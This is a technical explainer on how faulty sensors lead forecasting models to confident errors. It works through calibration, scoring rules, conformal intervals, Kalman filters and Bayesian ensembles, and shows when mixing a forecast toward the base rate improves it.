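# Confident errors from faulty sensors, and when a forecast should be widened

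## Sensor faults, probability forecasts and how both are measured

A sensor fault is a defect in the measuring chain that changes the recorded reading without a change in the quantity being measured. The defect can be in the instrument, in the cable or radio link behind it, or in the software that cleans the data. Predictive models in weather services, factories, hospitals and warning systems use sensor readings as input. Unless someone has built in a check, a model computes a forecast from a wrong reading the same way it would from a correct one.

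ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), produced a forecast of this kind on December 4, 2025, when it warned phones as far away as San Francisco of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary account, the processing center had mistaken signals from five seismometers for a single large event. Three stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centers malfunctioned, and a fourth because its seismometer malfunctioned. The fifth was in a town and triggered on local noise, so its instrument may well have been fine. Because three of the false readings had a common cause, their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent stations would have been. Graff (2025)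 reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that a scientist who works on the system said it should have discarded the bad data and that this was the first mistaken warning since alerts began in October 2019.

A forecaster who ignored every station that morning and repeated the long-run frequency of large earthquakes in Nevada would have done better. This is a base-rate forecast, which gives the same probability every time, based on how often the outcome occurs. It is easy to beat, but a model with a faulty input can do worse.

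### What a fault does to a reading

Let x be the reading a healthy sensor would have recorded and x′ the reading the model received. Most faults can then be written as a short formula.

| Fault | Recorded reading x′ | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x + b | Shifts by a constant |
| Scaling | kx | Swings too widely or too little |
| Drift | x + d(t), with d growing over time | Slides away slowly |
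| Noise | x + ε, with ε random around zero | Jitters |
| Clipping | x inside the limits, the nearer limit outside them | Flattens at the peaks |
| Stuck | c | Stays flat |

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, inject versions of all six into virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from easier measurements. They first rescale every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a bias of 3 means three standard deviations whether the channel measures temperature or voltage. In their opening example, an offset on the pulse channel of a wrist device corrupts the heart-rate estimate even though the other five channels are clean.

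Real faults also begin and end, so *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, gives the stuck fault an onset τ and a duration Δ. The reading equals c from τ until τ + Δ and is correct otherwise. The value c can lie inside the sensor's normal operating range, so a thermometer stuck at 15 °C passes any test that looks only for impossible temperatures. The sign of the fault is a lack of variation, which takes time to detect.

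The names for sensor faults are less standardized than the formulas. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset of up to 0.75 standard deviations across the whole input window, which this report calls a bias.

A faulty reading is harder to notice than a missing one because it arrives as an ordinary number, whereas a program has to handle a gap and an engineer can count how often gaps occur. Software can also turn a visible problem into a hidden one, as it did in Japan on August 18, 2025, when the national warning system briefly forecast magnitude 6.4 for an offshore earthquake of magnitude 4.6. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) explains the error in *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025). At two seabed stations, the velocity meters recorded values beyond a preset range, and a processing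 rule then froze the output of both the velocity meter and the accelerometer at the last value for several seconds. JMA names no defect in the accelerometers. The system calculates magnitude from displacement, which it gets by integrating acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration a adds a displacement of ½at², which keeps growing however little the seabed moves. JMA has since revised the preset range.

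It is harder to tell a faulty reading from a true change in the world. Windmann and colleagues can do so in an experiment because they corrupt the input history themselves, leave the target untouched, and compare the error with the error on the clean history. Any difference comes from the fault, but an operator in the field has no clean history to compare with. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) shows how much the difficulty depends on the type of fault. The method compares each reading with a forecast of it and raises an alarm when the mean or the spread of the residual passes a threshold. A sudden bias moves the mean at once, and a loss of precision raises the spread. A slow drift doesn't change the spread, and it moves the mean so gradually that it can pass for a natural change in the meter's working conditions.

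### Scoring a probability forecast

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, frost should come on about 30% of the nights when the model gave a 30% chance of frost, and the same agreement should hold at every other probability. In symbols, P(frost | forecast = p) = p. Sharpness is a separate property that describes how concentrated the forecasts are, and it can be measured without knowing any outcomes. Probabilities near 0 and 1 are sharp, and so are narrow intervals. A model that always forecasts the base rate is calibrated over the long run but is no sharper than the base rate itself, so calibration alone is weak evidence that a model is good.

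The equivalent measure for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Intervals stated at 90% should contain about 90% of outcomes. Forecasts are overconfident when their probabilities are more extreme, or their intervals narrower, than the outcomes justify. For example, frost might occur on only 60% of the nights when the forecast gave it a 90% chance, or 90% intervals might contain the outcome only half the time.

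Two scores each combine calibration and sharpness in a single number. Let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that is certain and wrong every time.
- The log loss is the average of −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. It has no upper limit. One forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the average infinite.

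Lower is better for both. Both are also proper scores, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe.

A raw score is hard to interpret, because rare events are easy to score well on. The skill score corrects for this by comparison with the base-rate forecast:

skill = 1 − (score of the model ÷ score of the base-rate forecast).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and a model that scores the same as the base rate has a skill of 0. Negative skill means that the user would have scored better by always forecasting the base rate.

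A made-up example shows how a sensor fault can make a calibrated model miscalibrated. Suppose that frost comes on 20% of nights and that a model's only input is a thermometer. While the thermometer works, the model is calibrated, giving a 90% chance of frost on about a fifth of nights and 2% on the rest. Then the thermometer sticks, and the model forecasts 90% every night if the stuck reading is cold, or 2% every night if it is mild.

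| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy thermometer | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Base rate, 20% every night | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stuck at a mild value, 2% every night | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Stuck at a cold value, 90% every night | 0.65 | 1.86 | −3.06 |

The lower rows follow from the expected Brier score of a constant forecast. If an event has frequency π and the forecast is always p, that score is π(1 − π) + (p − π)². The first term is the score from always forecasting the base rate, π, and the second is the penalty for forecasting a different constant. Because the penalty is never negative, a model whose only input is stuck cannot beat the base rate for that period, however good it was before, and it ties only if its forecast froze at the base rate. A model with several inputs may still beat it, since the healthy inputs still carry information.

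A forecast with negative skill can still contain useful information. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high still ranks the nights correctly from cold to mild, and the resulting probabilities may be badly off but easy to correct. Measured skill also depends on the base rate used for comparison. The annual frost frequency is a weak baseline in January and a worse one in July, and a model can look skillful against it just by accounting for the time of year.

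A skill score can also be calculated for models that predict a quantity rather than an event. The naive predictor then always gives the training mean, and the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the naive predictor's. Brandt and colleagues measure fragility by raising the severity of each fault step by step and recording where the model first becomes no better than the naive predictor. Their measures use root mean squared error, and those of Windmann and colleagues use mean squared error. Both depend only on how far the point forecast is from the outcome, so the scores would be the same whether a model doubled its interval widths under a fault or left them unchanged.

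### Split conformal prediction

Many point forecasters come with no interval at all, and a popular way to add one is split conformal prediction, which takes the width from past errors. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, sets out a weighted form of conformal calibration. With equal weights and absolute errors it comes down to this, for a target coverage of 1 − α:

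1. Split the past data in two. Fit the model on one part and then leave it alone.
2. For each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration set, compute the absolute error between prediction and outcome.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error.
4. For a new case, give the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

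The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the old cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked by size with the 99 old ones, so it falls in the first 90 with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the intervals will then be wide.

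If a sensor fails after step 3, the assumption no longer holds, because the new errors come from a different distribution while q is still based on the old ones. Suppose the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1 °C, giving a 90% interval of about ±1.64 °C, and a bias now adds 2 °C to every prediction. Coverage falls to about 36%, but the width of the interval does not change. Variants for shifted data reweight the old errors or adjust the width as new outcomes come in.

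Exchangeability can hold when the data contain faults, provided the faults occur in old and new cases alike. But the guarantee applies only to average coverage, which can hide poor coverage during faults. If faulty hours make up 5% of the total, 94% coverage in healthy hours and 20% in faulty ones still average about 90%.

### Why a faulty sensor is not ordinary covariate shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it receives in use. The most familiar type is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives this definition for classification. In an unusually cold winter, for example, the frost model receives more readings of −5 °C than it did in training, but the probability of frost given that reading is unchanged. The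 model may still have had few cold nights from which to learn that probability.

A sensor fault changes what a reading means. Let f(x) be the correct probability of frost at a true temperature x. If the thermometer reads b degrees too high, the correct probability for a recorded temperature x′ is f(x′ − b), but the model still computes f(x′). With b = 3, a recorded 2 °C means the air is at −1 °C. A reading of 2 °C is not unusual, and the training data may include thousands of nights with that reading, but they are misleading because the air really was at 2 °C on those nights. If the sensor instead multiplies the true temperature by k, the correct probability is f(x′/k). If the sensor is stuck and the model has no other input, the correct probability is the base rate, because the reading no longer depends on the weather. Subtracting a known bias recovers the true temperature, but no calculation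 can recover it from a stuck sensor's readings.

Readings alone may not reveal which kind of change has happened. In an example from Choi, an outcome is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor adds noise of variance 1, so the readings have mean 0 and variance 2. Later the readings have mean 2 and the same variance. If the sensor still responds to the outcome as before, the mean outcome has risen to 2, and the best estimate at a reading z is z/2 + 1. If the change is instead a covariate shift, the mean outcome is 1 and the best estimate is still z/2. The same model also allows a third explanation, that the outcome's distribution is unchanged and the sensor has acquired a bias of 2. The mean outcome is then still 0, and the best estimate is z/2 − 1. For a reading of 2, the three explanations give estimates of 2, 1 and 0. The distribution of readings is identical in all three, so telling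 them apart requires observed outcomes, a second instrument or a maintenance log. Choi's own method assumes a stable sensor, and Choi warns that aging or recalibration can violate this assumption.

The literature is inconsistent about what to call a change in measurement, and this can lead to the wrong correction. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) gives changes such as blur or brightness in images a separate name, measurement shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses covariate shift to describe a move from coughs recorded in silent rooms to coughs recorded on users' own phones. That classification may be harmless if a cough sounds much the same in both. But corrections for covariate shift assume that the old rule relating inputs to outcomes still holds, and it no longer does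 when a microphone or thermometer is biased.

A model's own uncertainty estimate may not catch a faulty sensor whose readings stay within the range of the training data. In an introductory example in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) fits a model to a sine curve between −π and π, and its predicted uncertainty grows once the input leaves that range. Such an estimate could flag a thermometer that jumps to 60 °C, but it might miss one stuck at 2 °C, because that reading is within the range on which the model was fitted.

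## Theory: why stated confidence stays high when the input is wrong

Most trained models compute their stated confidence from a formula that has no term for the chance that the reading is wrong. Two made-up examples are simple enough that we can calculate the effect of this omission exactly.

### A sensor with two readings

Suppose a river floods in 10% of periods, and a level sensor reads "high" in 90% of periods with a flood and 5% of periods without one. In 1,000 periods, the sensor gives 90 high readings with a flood and 45 without, so the right flood forecast after a high reading is 90/135, or 0.667. The other 10 floods fall among 865 low readings, so the right forecast after a low reading is 10/865, or 0.012. A model that gives these two probabilities is calibrated as long as the sensor works.

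| Sensor | Forecast | Floods forecast per 1,000 periods | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.667 or 0.012 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| Ignored (base rate) | 0.100 | 100 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Stuck on high | 0.667 | 667 | 0.411 | 1.029 |
| Stuck on low | 0.012 | 12 | 0.098 | 0.456 |

A sensor stuck on high makes the model far worse than the base rate by either score. A sensor stuck on low looks almost harmless by Brier score, at 0.098 against 0.090 for the base rate, but clearly harmful by log loss. The model's log loss on each flood is about 4.5, compared with 2.3 for a base-rate forecast. Log loss is probably the better guide here, since a warning system that gives a 1.2% chance before every flood is useless. The Brier score hardly changes because floods are rare and the model's forecast of 0.012 is close to the base rate of 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1.

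A score averaged over a long record can hide either fault. The model's overall Brier score stays better than the base rate's until the sensor has been stuck on high for 13.5% of the time, or stuck on low for 86.5% of it. Each limit equals the share of time a healthy sensor spends at that reading, and the algebra gives the same result for any sensor with two readings.

The model doesn't use the evidence in the sequence of readings. If the periods are independent, the probability that a healthy sensor reads high three times in a row is about 0.0025, so a run of highs soon becomes suspicious. The probability of ten lows in a row is 0.23, so it takes much longer to detect a sensor stuck on low. But the model's output depends only on the current reading, so the twentieth consecutive high produces the same 0.667 as the first. *Tureis* defines an outlier by comparison with an expected range, which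 usually comes from a window of past readings or from nearby sensors. A model whose only input is the current reading can't make either comparison.

### A sensor with a continuous reading

Let Y be the quantity the model predicts, on a scale where it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor records X, which is Y plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Y accounts for 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the variance of X, and the best forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0.8X and variance 0.2. Its 90% interval extends 0.74 on either side of the mean. The variance doesn't depend on X, so the stated variance remains 0.2 even when the sensor is faulty.

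The mean squared error under each fault follows in a line or two:

- A bias of b shifts every forecast by 0.8b, so the error is 0.2 + 0.64b².
- A sensor stuck at c gives a constant forecast of 0.8c, so the error is 1 + 0.64c².
- A sensor that multiplies readings by k changes the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.8k, so the error is 1 − 1.6k + 0.8k².

The base-rate forecast has mean 0 and variance 1, and its error is 1. The model's error rises above 1 once b exceeds 1.12 or k exceeds 2. As in the frost example, a stuck sensor can at best match the base rate, which here happens at c = 0. The log loss in the table is the average negative natural log of the density the forecast gave to the outcome.

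| Input | Mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.20 | 90% | 0.61 |
| Ignored (base rate) | 1.00 | 90% | 1.42 |
| Bias of 0.5 | 0.36 | 77% | 1.01 |
| Bias of 2 | 2.76 | 3% | 7.01 |
| Stuck at 0 | 1.00 | 54% | 2.61 |
| Stuck at 2 | 3.56 | 18% | 9.01 |
| Scaled by 2 | 1.00 | 54% | 2.61 |
| Scaled by 3 | 3.40 | 31% | 8.61 |

Calibration fails well before the point forecast stops beating the base rate. At a bias of 0.5, the forecast's squared error is still only about a third of the base rate's, but its 90% intervals already miss 23% of outcomes. At a bias of 1.12, the squared error matches the base rate's, and the intervals cover only 36% of outcomes. Log loss, which takes the stated variance into account, becomes worse than the base rate's at a bias of only 0.71. A fragility test of the kind Brandt and colleagues use would put the break-even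 at 1.12 and miss the one at 0.71.

In the row for a sensor stuck at 0, the model is overconfident but no less accurate than the naive predictor. Both forecast 0 every time, so their squared errors are identical. The only thing wrong with the model's forecast is its variance, which is 0.2 when it should be 1.

### Readings far outside the training range

A bad reading doesn't change the confidence in the Gaussian example, but it can raise the confidence of a classifier. Logistic regression computes a score a + wx, called the logit, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(a + wx)). Suppose a = 0 and w = 1. A reading of 2 then gives a probability of 88%. If a unit error multiplies the reading by ten, the logit is 20 and the probability differs from 1 by about two in a billion. The event still fails to happen 12% of the time, and the log loss is 20 each time it fails, so the average log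 loss is about 2.4. Forecasting 50% every time would give an average of 0.69. Scaling faults don't always produce overconfidence, though. A reading ten times too small gives a probability of 55%, which makes the model underconfident.

Many neural networks extrapolate in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved it for networks built from weighted sums and the function max(0, t), known as ReLU. The argument goes as follows:

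1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, the score for every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. If the input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From then on, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1, gives the leading class a probability that approaches 1.

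The result holds for almost every starting input. The only condition on the network is that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't help, because the gaps between scores still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence cases doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is high.

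The theorem does not directly cover every sensor fault. It requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it therefore does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It also does not directly cover a channel that software clips to a preset range. In addition, the theorem scales all the inputs together, whereas a single faulty sensor changes only one. The same reasoning works when only one input grows, provided that in the final region one class's score rises faster with that input than all the others. If the scores all have the same slope there, the confidence levels off.

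Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes as the input moves away from the data. That is safer than approaching 1, but it can still score worse than forecasting the base rate. For an event that occurs 10% of the time, a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10%.

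There is also evidence that some large networks do drift toward the base rate. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on data that differed from the training set. They measured the difference by how easily a small separate model could tell the two sets apart. The larger the difference, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. Networks that output a mean and a variance also gave larger variances as the difference grew. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing internal signals that line up poorly with the learned weights. These signals shrink from layer to layer, so the output depends mostly on constants built into the network, which alone give roughly the base-rate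 forecast. The pattern has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (ones altered deliberately to fool the network), and the researchers do not claim to know exactly when it can be relied on.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats both results as correct, each in its own setting. Far from its training data, a network either extends its last linear piece or falls back to a constant, and normalization layers and high-dimensional inputs make the constant more likely. The paper considers the fallback more dangerous in some respects, since a plausible mid-range number looks less suspicious than an absurd one. That worry is fair for point forecasts but seems wrong for probability forecasts, because a network that falls back to the base rate, with a spread to match, gives the forecast a user should want when the input contains no information. But a model with five or six numeric channels is probably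 closer to the setting Hein and colleagues studied than to that of Kang and colleagues, so nobody should count on the fallback.

### Faulty readings inside the training range

Extrapolation matters only if the fault produces unusual readings, and many faults don't. In the Gaussian example, a bias of 2 reduces the coverage of 90% intervals to 3%. But about 89% of the biased readings still lie within three standard deviations of the healthy mean, so a range check at that limit would flag only about one in nine of them, and it would never flag a sensor stuck at 2.

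A thermometer stuck at an ordinary temperature gives the model an input from the region where it has the most data and the best fit. The usual explanation of overconfidence, a lack of training data, therefore does not apply. Li and Hoiem's *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* gives a simple version of that explanation for image classifiers. Training fits the probability of each label given the input, and nothing constrains that probability where there are almost no training examples. The remedy in that case is to collect more data in those regions or lower confidence there. The paper also assumes that familiar and unfamiliar examples have the same relationship between input and label wherever their inputs overlap, and a sensor fault breaks that assumption.

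A more general argument applies to every measure of uncertainty. Let u(x) be any number that a model computes from its input, such as a predicted variance or the distance to the nearest training case. The model computes the same u(x′) whether a faulty or a healthy sensor recorded x′. No choice of u can therefore distinguish the two cases, and evidence of the fault has to come from outside the reading. A model that takes the last 50 readings as input may have such evidence, since 50 identical readings may be unlike anything in its training data.

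### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking something that changes over time, such as the position of a spacecraft, from noisy readings. It reports a variance with every estimate, and in its standard form that variance doesn't depend on the readings at all. In the simplest case the tracked quantity takes a random step of variance Q between readings, and the sensor's noise has variance R. If the current estimate has variance P, each cycle goes like this:

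1. Raise the variance to P + Q, to allow for the random step.
2. Compute the gain K = (P + Q)/(P + Q + R).
3. Move the estimate toward the new reading by K times the gap between them.
4. Reduce the variance to (1 − K)(P + Q).

The reading enters only at step 3. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) calls it surprising that the filter's stated accuracy does not depend on the data, and notes that an engineer can compute every variance before the first reading arrives. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of methods for combining models with observations, attributes this independence to the filter's linear and Gaussian assumptions and says it does not hold without them. It also warns that biased observations bias the filter's estimates.

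For example, with Q = 1 and R = 2, the filter settles at a gain of 0.5 and a stated variance of 1. If the sensor then develops a bias of 5, the estimate is off by an average of 2.5 after one faulty reading, 3.75 after two and 4.4 after three, and the average error approaches 5 as the faulty readings continue. The stated standard deviation stays at 1 throughout.

*Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* recommends watching the innovations, which are the gaps between each reading and the filter's forecast of it. This check does use the readings, but in the example it has only a few of them in which to detect the bias. A healthy innovation has a standard deviation of 2. The bias adds 5 to the first innovation, 2.5 to the second and 1.25 to the third, because the filter moves its estimate toward the faulty readings. Soon the innovations look normal again, but the estimate is wrong. A stuck sensor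 is worse in one way, because the estimate converges on the stuck value and the innovations shrink to zero. An alarm for large innovations may then stay silent while the true quantity drifts away, and after 100 steps the typical error is about 10. An alarm for unusually small innovations would catch this fault.

Another option in the review is to add the bias to the list of unknowns, so that the filter estimates it along with everything else. This works only if the unknowns are observable, meaning that enough readings could in principle determine them all. In the example, with one sensor and a constant bias, they are not observable, because the readings reveal only the sum of the true value and the bias. More data from the same sensor can't separate the two, but adding a second, unbiased sensor can.

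Weather and ocean forecasters often use the ensemble Kalman filter, which tracks many estimates of the state and takes their spread as the uncertainty. At each update, a biased reading shifts every estimate by the same amount, the gain times the bias, so the spread after the update is the same as it would have been with a correct reading. Later spreads can differ if the forecasting model is nonlinear.

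### Bayesian models and ensembles

A common reply to all of this is that the models above leave out a kind of uncertainty. Their coefficients are estimates, and a model that allowed for errors in them would be less confident in unfamiliar conditions. A Bayesian model does this with a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters θ given the training data D. Its forecast for a new input x* averages over that distribution:

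p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

A deep ensemble is a substitute that needs less computation. It consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement is the measure of uncertainty.

The second factor in the integral, the posterior over parameters, does not depend on the new input x*. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) points out that a new input therefore leaves this posterior unchanged in the classical model. *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (Zhou and Levine, 2021) makes the same point about any number of new inputs without outcomes. Even a thousand identical readings from a stuck thermometer would not change the posterior. The forecast's uncertainty can still vary with the input, though Slavutsky and Blei come close to saying it can't. The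 input enters through the first factor, and errors in a slope matter more for a large reading than for a small one.

The Gaussian example shows roughly how large that effect is. Suppose the model learns its slope of 0.8 from 1,000 training cases. The variance of the slope is then about 0.00016, and a reading x adds 0.00016x² to the stated variance of 0.2. For a sensor stuck at 2, the addition is a negligible 0.0006. If a units error turns a reading of 2 into 20, the addition is 0.064, and the stated standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.51. The forecast is off by about 14, so this increase is far too small, and it would be even smaller with more training data.

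For classifiers the Bayesian reply has a theorem behind it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give the weights of a two-class ReLU network a Gaussian distribution and show that its confidence far from the data then has a limit below 1. Doing this for the last layer alone is enough. With a single input and a weight of mean μ and standard deviation s, their approximation replaces the logit μx with

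z = μx / √(1 + (π/8)s²x²).

As x grows, z levels off at about 1.6μ/s, so confidence has an upper limit. With μ = 1, that limit is 83% for s = 1, 96% for s = 0.5, and above 99.9999% for s = 0.1, which a well-trained model might have. Kristiadi and colleagues note that assuming a wider prior can lower the limit, but it also makes the model underconfident on ordinary inputs. For an in-range reading of 2, with s = 0.1, the correction changes the forecast from 88.1% to 87.9%. So the theorem rules out certainty in the limit, but it offers little protection against a large scaling fault and almost none against a stuck sensor.

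Parameter uncertainty can even react to the wrong fault. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) examines pixels near the border of handwritten-digit images that are zero in every training example. The training data don't constrain the weights attached to these pixels, so the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. If noise later makes the pixels nonzero, the Bayesian average's predictions get much worse, while those of a network with only the single most probable set of weights are unaffected. A comparable sensor fault would be a channel that read zero throughout training and then became noisy. A Bayesian network can react strongly to that harmless channel and hardly at all to a frozen thermometer on which its forecasts depend. This is because parameter uncertainty reflects how little the training data varied in some direction, which need not be related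 to how wrong a reading is.

Ensembles have the same limitation. Every member receives the same faulty reading, and if that reading looks ordinary, the members agree because they all learned from many similar cases. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that disagreement is an incomplete measure of uncertainty even without a fault. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve with a part that was hard to learn. The networks made similar errors there, so their disagreement stayed low. They did give a larger noise estimate in that part, because they had seen their own errors during training, but they can't learn to do this for a fault that begins after training. A sensor fault changes the relationship between inputs and outcomes, which Jiménez and colleagues list as a separate source of uncertainty.

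Both papers on the unchanged posterior propose ways to let new inputs affect it, but neither looks promising for a stuck sensor. Zhou and Levine assume that each new input has one clear label, and adjust several networks to make more confident predictions on the new data. They rely on disagreement among the networks to keep the combined forecast from becoming overconfident. Their assumption is false for a stuck sensor, because the reading no longer indicates any particular outcome. The networks would also tend to agree on an in-range value, so the adjustment would probably make the forecast sharper. Slavutsky and Blei make the prior depend on the new input, which widens the forecast when that input is unusual in a way that matters for prediction. They acknowledge that the prior hardly moves when new inputs resemble the training data.

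This approach is most promising with redundant sensors, because a value can be ordinary on its own but strange in combination with others. A thermometer reading of 15 degrees is normal, but perhaps not when two other thermometers read −5. De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, studied a network that corrects a spacecraft's gyroscope using two star trackers, which measure the same rotation without drift. They injected noise, bias and drift, and also made the star trackers repeat their last value. Disagreement among five networks separated clean from corrupted data more clearly as the faults became more severe, but the noise variances that the networks output for clean and corrupted data overlapped. The result is only suggestive, because the paper says in one place that the faults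 were absent from training and in another that the ensembles were retrained with them.

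## Theory: when a wider forecast beats a sharp one

A forecaster who suspects a fault does not have to choose between trusting the reading and throwing it away. Let r be the fault probability, meaning the probability, given everything observed, that the current reading comes from a faulty sensor. The forecast for an outcome y after a reading x is then

P(y | x) = (1 − r) · P(y | x, healthy) + r · P(y | x, faulty).

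The healthy part is the model's usual sharp forecast. If the fault is a stuck sensor, the reading contains no information about y, so the faulty part reduces to P(y | faulty). If faults are also no more common before one outcome than before another, that is simply the base rate, and the best forecast is

(1 − r) × sharp forecast + r × base-rate forecast.

If r is right, this mixture is the outcome's true distribution given what the forecaster knows. No other forecast can then beat it on average under any proper score, by the definition in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

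In the river example, a high reading gives a flood probability of 0.667, and the base rate is 0.1. With r = 0.3, the mixture is 0.7 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.50. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.28 for the sharp forecast and 0.41 for the base rate. The sharp forecast differs from the mixture by r times the gap between 0.667 and 0.1, and the base rate differs from it by 1 − r times that gap. The sharp forecast therefore has a lower expected Brier score than the base rate until r reaches one half, though the break-even point is different under other scores.

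If the fault is a bias, the faulty-sensor part of the mixture should differ from the base rate, because the readings still contain some information. In the Gaussian example, the outcome has variance 1 and the sensor adds noise of variance 0.25. If a fault adds an unknown bias with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the best forecast after a reading x has mean 0.19x and variance 0.81. That is close to the base rate's mean of 0 and variance of 1, so the simple mixture is a fair approximation when the unknown bias is large, but a poor one when it is small.

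### When sensors fail in the conditions being forecast

Floods wash gauges away, and strong shaking overloads seismometers. In cases like these, a fault is evidence about the outcome, so the base rate is the wrong fallback.

Suppose the river sensor fails in 1% of ordinary periods but in 10% of periods with a flood. The odds of a flood start at 1 to 9, and a failure multiplies them by 10, the ratio of the two failure rates, so the probability of a flood given a failure is 53%. A forecaster who noticed the failure and forecast the long-run frequency of 10% would be badly overconfident that the river was safe. The mixture rule still works if P(flood | faulty) replaces the base rate. The healthy part of the mixture also changes slightly, because a working sensor is now weak evidence against a flood.

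*Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (Japan Meteorological Agency, 2013) reports that strong shaking in Japan's 2011 earthquake saturated most of the country's broadband seismometers, so the agency could not compute the more reliable kind of magnitude within the usual 15 minutes. The tsunami later destroyed or damaged coastal gauges, which is why the record for Soma is "9.3 meters or higher". The agency's first magnitude estimate was 7.9 instead of the eventual 9.0 because its quick method uses short-period waves, which hardly grow once an earthquake passes magnitude 8, and not because sensors failed. Forecasters accepted the estimate partly because it matched the magnitude of 7 to 8 they expected in that region.

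Under the agency's new procedure, when it suspects that a quick magnitude estimate is too low, it bases the first warning on the largest earthquake expected in the area or on a predefined maximum, rather than on a base rate. The warning describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" without giving a height in meters. The agency chooses to err toward overestimation because a later correction may not reach people after a power failure. The procedure would probably be miscalibrated as a probability forecast, but it makes sense as a warning policy because drowning is worse than an unnecessary evacuation.

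Forecasters can't easily estimate how much more often sensors fail in extreme conditions, because extremes are rare and failed sensors leave gaps in the record. A forecaster with only three or four extreme events can't tell whether sensors fail 10 times as often or 3 times as often. If they fail 3 times as often, the probability of a flood given a failure would be 25%, still well above the base rate.

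### Computing the fault probability

Bayes' rule gives r from the reading and a few assumptions about faults. In the Gaussian example, healthy readings have mean 0 and variance 1.25; call their density h(x). Suppose 1% of readings come from a stuck sensor, and the stuck value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and 5, which gives it a density of 0.1. Then

r = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × h(x)).

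| Reading | Healthy density h(x) | Fault probability r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.072 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.0097 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.00059 | 63% |
| 4.5 | 0.00011 | 90% |

A reading of 0 lowers the probability of a fault below the 1% assumed at the start, because healthy sensors give such readings more often than stuck ones do. The high values of r depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 0.1% of readings came from stuck sensors, r for a reading of 4.5 would be 48% instead of 90%.

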